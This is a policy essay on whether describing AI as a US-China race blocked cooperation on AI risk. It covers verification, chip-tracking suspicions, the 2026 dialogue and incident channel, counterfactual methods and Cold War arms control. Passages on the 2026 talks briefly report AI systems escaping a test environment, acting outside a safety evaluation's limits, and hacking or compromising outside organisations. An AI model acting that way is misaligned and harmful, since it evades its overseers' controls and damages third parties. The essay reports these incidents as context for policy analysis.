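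The United States and China have done the same with AI. In Lima they affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons without any means of checking it. In September 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had agreed to an incident channel, which they did without waiting for new verification technology. That November they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, although Harack and colleagues consider military AI the hardest area to verify. The difficulty of verification therefore cannot explain why no second round of talks followed Geneva, or why the two governments had no incident channel in 2024.

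The governments could exchange testing methods without verifying anything. If they exchanged results, each would want proof that the other had tested the model it actually used and not a weaker version. Scher and Thiergart think security features on some existing chips could help provide this proof, though perhaps not against a determined government. The difficulty of getting such proof might have limited how far joint testing went, but it does not explain why American officials ruled out every form of technical collaboration before the Geneva talks.

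The difficulty of verification is a much stronger explanation for the failure to agree on a verified limit on development. In 2024, neither government could have checked such a limit without sending inspectors into the other's data centres, and neither offered to admit them. Even perfect inspections might not have been enough. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats verification as one of several worries that could disrupt the new official talks, alongside doubts about each government's intentions.

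### How distrust makes verification harder

Race framing can change how much checking a government demands, so verification is not a fully separate explanation. Suppose the United States gains 10 points from an agreement if China complies and loses 40 if China cheats undetected. The United States gains on average as long as the chance of undetected cheating is below 20 per cent. If officials come to believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate permanently, they might put the loss at 990 points. The chance they can tolerate then falls to 1 per cent, and inspections that were previously good enough could become inadequate.

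Harack and colleagues also argue, without giving numbers, that states want more reliable verification when they think the stakes are higher. But if a decisive strategic advantage really is possible, the stricter demand is reasonable, and the people who warned of that advantage are not to blame for the failure to meet the demand.

Fear of losing the race may also have reduced work on verification. Baker and colleagues write that American and Chinese lawmakers both seem to have retreated from more ambitious AI regulation because neither country wants to fall behind. A government with no plans to limit AI has little reason to fund tools for checking compliance, and a limit looks unrealistic without them. American and Soviet scientists faced a similar problem during the Cold War. Bucknall and colleagues recall that these scientists worked on ways to monitor nuclear weapons in the Joint Verification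 Experiment, which helped later arms-control agreements. The US government refused technical collaboration in 2024, which ruled out an official equivalent for AI.

Some of the most detailed work on verification nevertheless came from RAND, where three of the five authors of Baker and colleagues' study worked.

An earlier start would probably not have made a verified limit possible by 2026. If the governments had begun serious work right after the Woodside summit in November 2023, the five years that Harack and colleagues allow would have ended in late 2028. Ansari cites an estimate that would have put secure on-chip mechanisms in wide use between 2029 and 2031. Devices outside the chip might have been ready sooner, and inspections needed only permission. Race framing may therefore have delayed when a strict limit becomes practical, but it did not prevent an agreement that the governments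 could otherwise have verified in 2024.

### Chinese suspicion of chip tracking

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Washington had just decided to let the company sell to China again. Fortune (2025) reported fears that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. In a notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers to mean the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill. The regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and submit evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's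 cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

The fear is reasonable, though Beijing may have had other motives too, such as pushing Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. A feature that lets an inspector locate a chip, or disable it after a violation, could also let Washington do so for its own purposes. China could not easily rule this out because, as Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. American inspectors would face the same problem with a Huawei chip. Ansari adds that remote shutdown would give great power to the few countries that make advanced chips, above all the United States, and expects many governments to find this unacceptable.

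American policy made the problem worse. Congress was considering chip tracking as a way to enforce export controls on China, and China's regulator treated it as a threat. An American negotiator who later proposed the same technology as a neutral safeguard for both countries would have trouble persuading Beijing. This is some evidence for the critics' third premise for the most demanding agreements, although the export controls worsened the problem more directly than talk of a race did.

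Chinese distrust of American chips need not extend to every verification method. Devices built jointly by the two governments would avoid much of the problem, and China already accepts international inspectors at its chemical plants. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western experts published on 24 November 2026, describes how verification could expand cooperation between the two countries. Lu Chuanying, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a persistent critic of the race framing, helped write it. Nearly 16 months after the summons, Chinese experts were still willing to publish proposals for verifying AI, though Beijing had not agreed to any of them.

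## Official talks under a US government committed to winning the race

While experts from both countries worked on ways to verify an agreement, their governments resumed talks on AI. The US administration was openly committed to beating China, so 2025 and 2026 are a useful test of the critics' argument. If race framing rules out cooperation on AI risk, this administration should have agreed on nothing with Beijing.

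### Race language in the White House

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The administration wrote in the first sentence that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan proposed stricter enforcement of chip controls and efforts to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. It also proposed testing advanced models for national security risks, so the administration saw at least some work on dangerous AI as compatible with winning.

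Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he compared worries about AI safety to what he calls hoaxes, such as climate change, and said of AI that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026).

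By then some AI companies were asking for restraint. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and Sam Altman slowed OpenAI's work too. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the administration flatly rejected calls to slow down, citing the race with China. Technology companies had used the same argument against regulation for years.

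The administration's actions were less consistent than its language about winning the race. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes a strict, nominally voluntary government review of new models before release. In the summer, officials also restricted the release of an American model, Anthropic's Fable, although Prescott notes that they soon lifted the restrictions.

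### From Beijing to Washington

Official AI talks stopped after the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 and did not resume during Biden's last eight months in office or about the first 16 months of Trump's term. During Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Its first reported session took place that September, about 28 months after the Geneva meeting.

The May agreement had little in it. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit as a set of deals for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". Fudan University thought the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw uncertain promise in the new channels. Stan reported that the two sides had signed nothing on AI guardrails in Beijing. Two months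 later, the governments had still announced few details of the dialogue, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

The talks became more concrete in September. Before meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that the United States led in AI and was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks". Bessent expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models. The two met on 20 September, two days before Trump's UN speech. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasted these discussions with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

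Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a state visit. The next day he said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The article described Xi's remark as showing some openness to setting boundaries, but Xi did not name any, and the Chinese government had endorsed human control of AI many times before.

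At the summit, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with another exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House published a fact sheet with two results on AI, and the Chinese government soon published its own list. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh. Hours before the fact sheet appeared, as the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement.

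The American and Chinese texts on AI are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording, as they had for the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. The main difference is that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

### What the incident channel lacks

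Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stan found none in the White House fact sheet, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which leaves much to judgement. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had recently acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation. It is unclear from the published terms whether Beijing should report an event like that, or only one that causes damage in the United States.

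It is also unclear who would answer a call on the channel. Prescott cites a Politico report that the channel may amount to Bessent and his Chinese counterpart phoning each other, and a *WIRED* report that a more formal system lacked Trump's approval and China's explicit consent. The second criticism was partly out of date when Prescott published it on 30 September, because the Chinese government had listed the channel among the summit's results four days earlier. Beijing had therefore agreed to have a channel, but there are no reports that it had agreed to a particular design.

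Bessent has suggested a more ambitious agenda. He said future discussions could cover protocols for responding to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Such an official agenda would be close to what American and Chinese scientists asked for in their London statement.

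Other officials set limits in advance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A few days after the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed continued talks with Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The governments therefore still disagree about global institutions, as they did in Geneva, but a two-country dialogue lets them postpone that argument.

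### Whether the dialogue has met

The two governments have probably held one session of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their "first dialogue" on AI during the September trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Express Tribune reported instead that the first talks would take place in November. Both governments called the November session the "next" exchange, which supports the ministry's account. The ministry presumably did not count Geneva because diplomats had arranged that meeting outside the trade talks.

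The September session was part of a meeting that also covered trade and rare earths. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. The earlier Geneva meeting was only about AI. Trade officials led both sides in New York. Technical officials may have joined later working-level meetings, but neither government has published a list of participants.

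Neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted their conversations there as the second session. If they did, they published no agenda or result.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

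Exchanging practices is a smaller step than testing models together, and one of Biden's diplomats had raised a similar idea in 2024. Even so, an administration that spoke much more forcefully than Biden's about an AI race was publicly considering a step towards the technical collaboration that American officials had ruled out before the Geneva talks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne quotes two versions of the principle from the interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile would violate the first version but perhaps not the second, so the difference would matter in any written agreement.

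No such text seems to exist. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for human control of AI, and does not mention military AI, the dialogue or guardrails. This does not show that Bessent was wrong, because governments leave many things out of their summaries. But the Lima commitment of 2024 appeared in both governments' accounts, so the Shenzhen principle, though broader, is much less firmly established.

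The guardrails are even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, says the leaders agreed to establish guardrails but names none. Thorbecke writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", also without details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

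The table places the results of 2026 on the five levels of agreement.

| Level of agreement | Result by early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | A principle on military AI and unspecified guardrails, both from Shenzhen | American oral accounts and news reports |
| Regular dialogue | Established in September; one session reported | Matching official texts |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September; not known to be working | Matching official texts |
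| Shared testing practice | An exchange of practices expected | Bessent's speech |
| Verified limit on development | None | – |

The governments made more progress on dialogue and an incident channel than on joint statements, which should be the easiest level of cooperation. They may not have tried to write a joint text on AI risk. Trump had little use for a document about a danger he compared to a hoax, but he could accept a telephone line without saying that the danger was real.

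### Two readings of the same record

People who doubt the critics reply that this administration describes AI as a race and published a plan to win it, yet still agreed to talks and an incident channel with China. Race language was as strong in early 2025, when there were no talks, as in September 2026, when there were, so it cannot by itself explain why talks took place in one period and not the other.

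Bessent offered a way to reconcile wanting to win the race with wanting a rival's weapons to stay under control. He told CNBC that a rule requiring human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", but also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Wanting to win the race can even be a reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued at an Asia Society event in July 2026 that dialogue would reveal China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand those vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument could persuade hawks in Washington, but a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to send delegates who disclosed nothing,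 and the talks might then continue for years without making AI safer.

The critics can answer that the talks have produced little, and that Trump himself has linked this to the race. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. This is more direct evidence for the critics' second premise than anything from the Biden years, because a president with the power to accept limits gave the American lead as his reason for resisting them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly told ABC News that both governments had "professed the value of AI for global competition", which made aggressive joint action very difficult.

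Trump also had reasons besides the race with China to oppose international regulation of AI. At the UN he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his administration asked the G20 countries not to govern it. He would probably oppose a strong international regulator even if China had no AI industry. Jake Sullivan noticed that Trump's incoming team preferred light regulation, before the 2025 plan existed.

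Beijing did not offer Trump a slowdown. In mid-September the Chinese foreign ministry objected to American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Trump said that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also". He was roughly right about the pace of development, though China does want international rules through the UN. Since neither government was seeking a verified limit, race framing could have been enough to keep Washington from agreeing to one, but the two countries could also have failed to agree without it.

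Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, is the harshest critic of the September summit. He argues that Trump, Xi and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action", and that this may be remembered as a fatal blunder if a serious incident comes before governments act. His best evidence is that while technology executives attended the state dinner for Xi, OpenAI was reporting that it had paused training of its most capable models after one escaped its test environment. Prescott accepts that the two countries are racing for technological superiority and, much like Sullivan, concludes that this makes guardrails more important. He criticizes what Trump chose to do, which suggests that he thinks a different president could have done more in the same race.

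Others expected less and were less disappointed. Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund noted that recent engagement had produced little but frustration, but thought the talks might lay a foundation for more serious coordination later. Analysts cited by CBS News saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. These hopes are reasonable, but governments have not yet used the channel, and there would be much more reason for hope if officials had tested it or published a procedure for using it.

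The record of 2026 shows that race framing does not make dialogue or an incident channel impossible, though it could still delay them. Officials who believe in a race may need more alarming evidence before they agree to talk. If so, less committed officials would have agreed sooner given the same evidence.

### Why talks resumed in 2026

The evidence did become more alarming in April, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chow reports that the model increased high-level concern about AI in both countries, and the leaders agreed to resume talks the following month. Attributing the agreement to this concern fits the timing well and explains why the talks were about AI, which general goodwill between the governments would not explain.

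The security incidents came too late to explain the May decision, but they probably helped turn a vague promise into an incident channel. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month, and similar reports followed about Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi-K3. Because one of the models was Chinese, officials in Beijing could not treat the problem as purely American. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that AI topped the September agenda because of concern about catastrophic risks.

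The two governments could discuss AI through their existing trade talks, since Bessent and He Lifeng were already meeting regularly to maintain the truce in the tariff war. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's emphasis in May on "strategic stability" as an attempt to extend the truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue suited that purpose because it pleased Washington and required little of Beijing. Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue integral to a relationship of strategic stability, which fits this interpretation.

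The two leaders' preferences also mattered. They held three summits between May and November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and Trump's praise for a "very special relationship". A president less interested in personal diplomacy with Xi might not have created so many occasions for agreement. But Trump also wanted good relations with Xi in 2025, when no AI talks took place, so his liking for Xi is unlikely to have been enough to produce them.

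More capable models therefore best explain why the governments talked about AI, and the trade truce best explains how they could do so during a technology dispute. Neither required anyone to stop describing AI as a race. The dependence on trade also makes the dialogue vulnerable, because China has often suspended risk-reduction talks when other parts of the relationship went wrong. The truce is due to expire in January 2027, and Trump and Xi left its future to a fourth meeting, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An AI dialogue that survived the collapse of the truce would be much better evidence of a shared concern about AI than anything the two governments agreed in 2026.

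## What would have happened without the race framing

The talks of 2026 show that American leaders could call AI a race and still negotiate with China, but not what the two governments would have agreed to in 2024 if fewer people in Washington had believed in the race. Nobody can observe that history, though political scientists have developed ways to distinguish careful guesses about it from guesses that merely suit an argument.

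### How to judge a might-have-been

Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who cannot run an experiment can test a causal claim in two ways. They can look for real cases that resemble the one in question but lack the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it. The United States and China have only one relationship over AI, with at least five possible obstacles to agreement, so the record alone cannot separate their effects. An imagined case without the race framing needs support from known facts and from general principles about how governments behave.

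Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out rules for such thought experiments in a 1996 book, and *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) revised them. The first rule is to be clear about both the change and the outcome. "Without the race framing" could mean that researchers kept quiet, or that Biden's advisers heard the story and rejected it, and the effects would have differed. The outcome also has to be defined as a particular agreement reached by a particular date.

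The imagined change should also be small. In one of Levy's examples, a few disputed ballots in Florida make Al Gore president in 2000. This is easy to imagine because it leaves Saddam Hussein and most of American politics as they were. What Gore would have done is still uncertain, and the political scientist Frank Harvey has argued that he would probably have invaded Iraq too. If America had never regarded China as a rival, its trade, alliances and elections would all have been different, and nobody could say which of these had improved its AI diplomacy. Levy also warns against imagining that leaders chose an option they had avoided for fear of a political backlash. For example, Biden might have offered China chips in return for safety commitments in 2024, but probably only with a different Congress.

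Removing one cause of war can create another. Stephen Van Evera blamed the First World War partly on European leaders' belief in the advantages of striking first. Scott Sagan replied that with purely defensive armies the great powers might have been unable to protect their allies, which could have led to other wars. Fearon uses this dispute to explain "cotenability", the condition that an imagined change must be compatible with everything the argument holds fixed.

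Claims about what would have happened are more reliable when they involve fewer steps, because every step has to hold, as with the critics' four premises. Someone might claim that if researchers had kept quiet, the chip controls would have been narrower, the Geneva talks would have gone better, a second round would have followed, and the governments would then have shared testing methods. Even if each step is likely, the whole sequence could still be improbable.

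People also tend to favour the imagined histories that suit them. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) interviewed 15 specialists, sorted American opinion on China into four schools, and estimated how each school would revise its forecasts under alternative histories, such as one in which the United States never invaded Iraq and Afghanistan. None of the four histories they tried made a likely event unlikely. The most worried school would have lowered its estimate of the chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years only from 39 to 32 per cent if Taiwan had prepared better for its defence.

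This was a pilot study in which Scoblic and colleagues estimated the specialists' probabilities themselves, and none of the four histories concerned AI. It is still a useful warning about supposed turning points. Critics of security-oriented researchers have an obvious reason to think the researchers' silence would have changed a great deal, just as the researchers have an equally good reason to think it would have changed nothing.

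### Three alternative histories

The table describes three histories that remove different amounts of the race framing, and what would probably have followed in each.

| Alternative | What changes | What stays | Geneva, May 2024 | Lima, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent researchers | CSET, RAND and similar researchers never describe AI as a contest with China | Companies and Congress still do | Similar talks, perhaps with a smaller dispute over chips | Little change, or less American interest in the nuclear commitment |
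| Chip controls without AGI rhetoric | Nobody influential says that the first country to build AGI will dominate | The controls of October 2022 | The same dispute over chips, if the talks take place | Little change |
| Neither controls nor AGI rhetoric | Both disappear | Tariffs, restrictions on Huawei and older hostility | More time for AI risk, and a better chance of a second round | Perhaps an earlier or fuller statement |

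If researchers had kept quiet from 2019, the race story would still have reached Washington, because its promoters were easy to replace. Altman and Zuckerberg had told versions of it before CSET opened, and AI companies kept telling it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning to the government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Such statements would have served as what Levy calls a "redirecting" counterfactual, an event that returns an imagined history to its original course. His example is a remark by McGeorge Bundy, a White House national security adviser, about the Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965, which many people see as a cause of the American escalation in Vietnam. Bundy said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you missed one, another would come along shortly.

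It is less clear that the chip controls would have been introduced in the same form. Some of the researchers who wrote about the race also helped design the controls, so a scenario in which they don't write about it but the controls are unchanged may fail Fearon's test of compatibility. If the controls had come later or covered less, the Chinese delegation in Geneva would have had less to complain about, but it probably wouldn't have been more interested in AGI.

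If the researchers had stayed silent, an agreement in Lima might even have been less likely, because in 2021 the NSCAI, whose members included CSET's founding director, had recommended seeking much the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

The export controls could plausibly have happened without AGI rhetoric, because Biden approved them months before ChatGPT was released and the Commerce Department gave mainly military reasons for them. The Geneva talks would probably have gone much as they did, because China's official complaint was about US restrictions, which the Americans would still have refused to discuss.

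Without AGI rhetoric, however, the Geneva talks might never have taken place. American officials wanted the talks because they were worried about advanced AI, and that worry spread in Washington together with the idea that the first country to build AGI would dominate. This counterfactual is therefore plausible only if officials could have feared losing control of AI without also fearing that they would lose the race. The Bletchley Declaration suggests they could have, since its signatories warned of catastrophic harm and presented it as a shared problem. The outcome in Lima would have changed least, since the obstacles Sullivan described there, Chinese suspicion and Russian opposition, had little to do with AGI.

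Cooperation would have had its best chance without either the export controls or the race rhetoric, but that is a much larger change to history. The Chinese delegation would have lost its main complaint. The Americans, with less technology protection to defend, might not have ruled out technical collaboration in advance. A second round of talks and an exchange of testing methods would have become plausible. But Chinese officials who considered loss of control an academic worry would have had no new reason to find it urgent. Chinese laboratories would also have had more chips, and stronger Chinese models might have made Beijing take the dangers seriously sooner or persuaded it that China could win the race.

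None of these histories can show whether the framing did more harm than the chip controls. Fearon argues that to rank two causes, one has to imagine each without the other and compare the results. That requires a fourth history, with race framing but no controls. The closest real example is the period after Washington relaxed some controls in July 2025, but more capable models also came out and a trade truce began before the two governments agreed to resume talks.

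### The chance that the framing prevented an agreement

Suppose two governments did not reach a particular agreement, and let *p* be the chance that they would have reached it. If race framing never helps, the chance that it prevented the agreement is:

(*p* without framing − *p* with framing) ÷ (1 − *p* with framing)

*Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) uses the term "probability of necessity" for the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both happened. Epidemiologists use it to ask whether a patient would have stayed healthy without some exposure. Courts ask a similar question when deciding whether a defendant's action "more probably than not" caused an injury. Here the cause is race framing and the outcome is the absence of an agreement.

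The table applies the formula to a verified limit on AI development and to an incident line in 2024. All the probabilities are invented.

| | Verified limit | Incident line |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement with framing | 3% | 50% |
| Chance of agreement without framing | 7% | 80% |
| Chance that framing prevented it, given that it failed | 0.04 ÷ 0.97, or about 4% | 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60% |

In 97 of 100 imagined histories with race framing, the governments do not agree to a verified limit. Removing the framing would produce a verified limit in only four of those 97. In 50 of the 100 histories, the governments have no incident line, and removing the framing would produce an incident line in 30 of those 50.

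In these figures, the framing cuts the chance of a verified limit by more than half and the chance of an incident line by just over a third. Yet it is 15 times as likely to explain the missing line as the missing limit, because a limit would almost certainly have failed anyway. By the courts' standard, the framing would be responsible for the missing line but not for the missing limit. Critics therefore have a better case about the incident line the two governments lacked in 2024 than about a treaty to restrain AGI. The governments agreed to an incident channel in September 2026, so that complaint is about a delay of around two years.

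A small chance of having made the difference can still mean a large expected loss. If a verified limit would reduce AI risk ten times as much as an incident line, then lowering the chance of a limit by four percentage points is worse than lowering the chance of a line by 30, because 4 × 10 is more than 30. Someone could therefore accept the 4 per cent figure and still think the framing's worst effect was making a verified limit less likely.

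The two probabilities must also describe histories that differ only in the framing. Before 2017, American officials talked less about an AI race, but there were also no trade-war tariffs and AI was much weaker. An analyst who based the 80 per cent on that period would wrongly attribute the effects of these other differences to the framing.

### If the framing also drew attention to AI

Race framing may sometimes have helped diplomacy, because a president who hears that AI will decide the balance of power has a reason to put it on a summit agenda.

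One is to lower the chance of agreement without the framing. Leaders might have heard less about AI and so cared less about it, in which case the chance of an incident line might have been 60 per cent instead of 80. The formula then gives only 20 per cent (0.10 ÷ 0.50). If the chance without the framing was below 50 per cent, the framing made a line more likely on balance.

The other effect raises the estimate. Suppose the original 80 and 50 per cent still hold, but in ten of every 100 histories the leaders agree to a line only because talk of a race made them notice AI. For the total still to fall by 30, the framing must have prevented a line in 40 histories. Those 40 are among the 50 histories without a line, so the chance that the framing prevented it is 80 per cent. The formula therefore gives a minimum when a cause sometimes helps, as Tian and Pearl show.

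Averages can also hide harm. In an example from *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), an exposure lowers the chance of an outcome from 80 to 10 per cent in one group and raises it from 10 to 40 per cent in another. In the second group, the exposure causes at least three-quarters of the cases among exposed people, even if it does more good than harm overall. Similarly, race framing might have helped get AI onto the agenda at Woodside and then discouraged technical collaboration in Geneva.

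But the two leaders had other reasons to notice AI. ChatGPT was hard to ignore, and Siddiqui and colleagues recall that Henry Kissinger talked to Xi in 2023 about the need for cooperation on AI risks. Without the race framing, AI would probably have lost some, but not most, of the leaders' attention.

### When several obstacles were each enough

The absence of a verified limit may have two sufficient causes. Without race framing, the difficulty of verification would probably still have prevented a limit. If inspectors had solved that problem, distrust might have prevented one instead. If we consider removing only one obstacle at a time, each will therefore seem to make no difference.

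Tian and Pearl deal with part of this problem by separating necessity from sufficiency. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a cause would bring about an outcome in a case where both were absent. Here, it is the chance that race framing would have prevented an agreement the two governments would otherwise have reached. Under the same assumptions as before, it equals the fall in the chance of agreement due to framing, divided by the chance of agreement without framing. The invented figures give 57 per cent for a verified limit (0.04 ÷ 0.07) and about 38 per cent for an incident line (0.30 ÷ 0.80). Race framing could therefore be very damaging to a verified limit, more so than to an incident line, and still explain little of the limit's absence, because a limit was unlikely even without the framing.

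One obstacle can also hide the effect of another. The first row of this table repeats the invented chances of a verified limit, and the second shows what those chances might be if each government could reliably check the other.

| | With race framing | Without race framing |
|---|---|---|
| Poor verification | 3% | 7% |
| Good verification | 10% | 50% |

Removing the framing raises the chance of an agreement by four percentage points when verification is poor and by 40 when it is good. If an agreement failed despite good verification, the chance that the framing had prevented it would be 44 per cent (0.40 ÷ 0.90). The framing made little difference in 2024, but it could become one of the main obstacles as the technology for checking compliance improves, so even people who think it did little harm in the past have a reason to worry about it.

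The spread of the race story may also have had more than one sufficient cause. If industry would have spread it just as widely without the researchers, then the researchers did not prevent an agreement, but that does less to excuse them morally. When two factories each pour enough poison into a river to kill the fish, neither owner is excused because the other's poison would have killed the fish anyway.

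### Three attempts at agreement in the Cold War

US–Soviet relations provide real cases to compare with these imagined ones. The two governments described each other as mortal threats for decades. They failed to agree on controlling nuclear technology in 1946 but reached important agreements in 1963 and 1972.

| Year | Proposal | Relations at the time | Main means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
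| 1946 | International control of atomic energy | Recent allies, increasingly distrustful | Inspectors inside each country | Failure |
| 1963 | A ban on nuclear tests except underground | Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis | Detection from outside | Treaty |
| 1972 | Limits on missile launchers and missile defences | On opposite sides of the Vietnam War | Satellites | Two agreements |

The 1946 proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose consultants included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new UN commission, substantially revised their plan and presented it that June. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union answered within days with a plan to ban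 the bombs first, and talks had failed by the end of the year.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, was overdetermined. The American and Soviet governments expected very different things from an agreement and had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. Friendlier language would probably not have saved the plan.

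The 1963 test ban treaty is the closest parallel to the dispute over AI. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union. The gap turned out not to exist, so he had helped to spread a false story about a race. Less than three years after taking office, he signed the treaty. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections to detect them. They also set up a hotline that year, which is the obvious precedent for an AI incident line.

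Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in May 1972, weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, cites the accords as proof that even bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. It also concedes that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing existing arsenals. The accords mainly stopped some kinds of growth, which required smaller concessions from each side than disarming would have.

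Hostile rhetoric was not enough to prevent these agreements. The two governments failed to agree in 1946, when they had recently been allies, and succeeded after much worse hostility. Ease of verification fits the results better, since neither successful agreement involved sending inspectors into the other country. But there are only three cases, and other things changed between them. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and by 1972 each had enough weapons to destroy the other.

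The comparison is also consistent with race framing causing a harmful delay. The test ban came 17 years after the Baruch Plan, and hostile rhetoric may have been part of the reason. American legislators still thought the early failure worth studying a quarter of a century later, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* appeared after the 1972 accords to help the country prepare for the next round of SALT. Governments may not have that much time to learn from a failed negotiation over AI.

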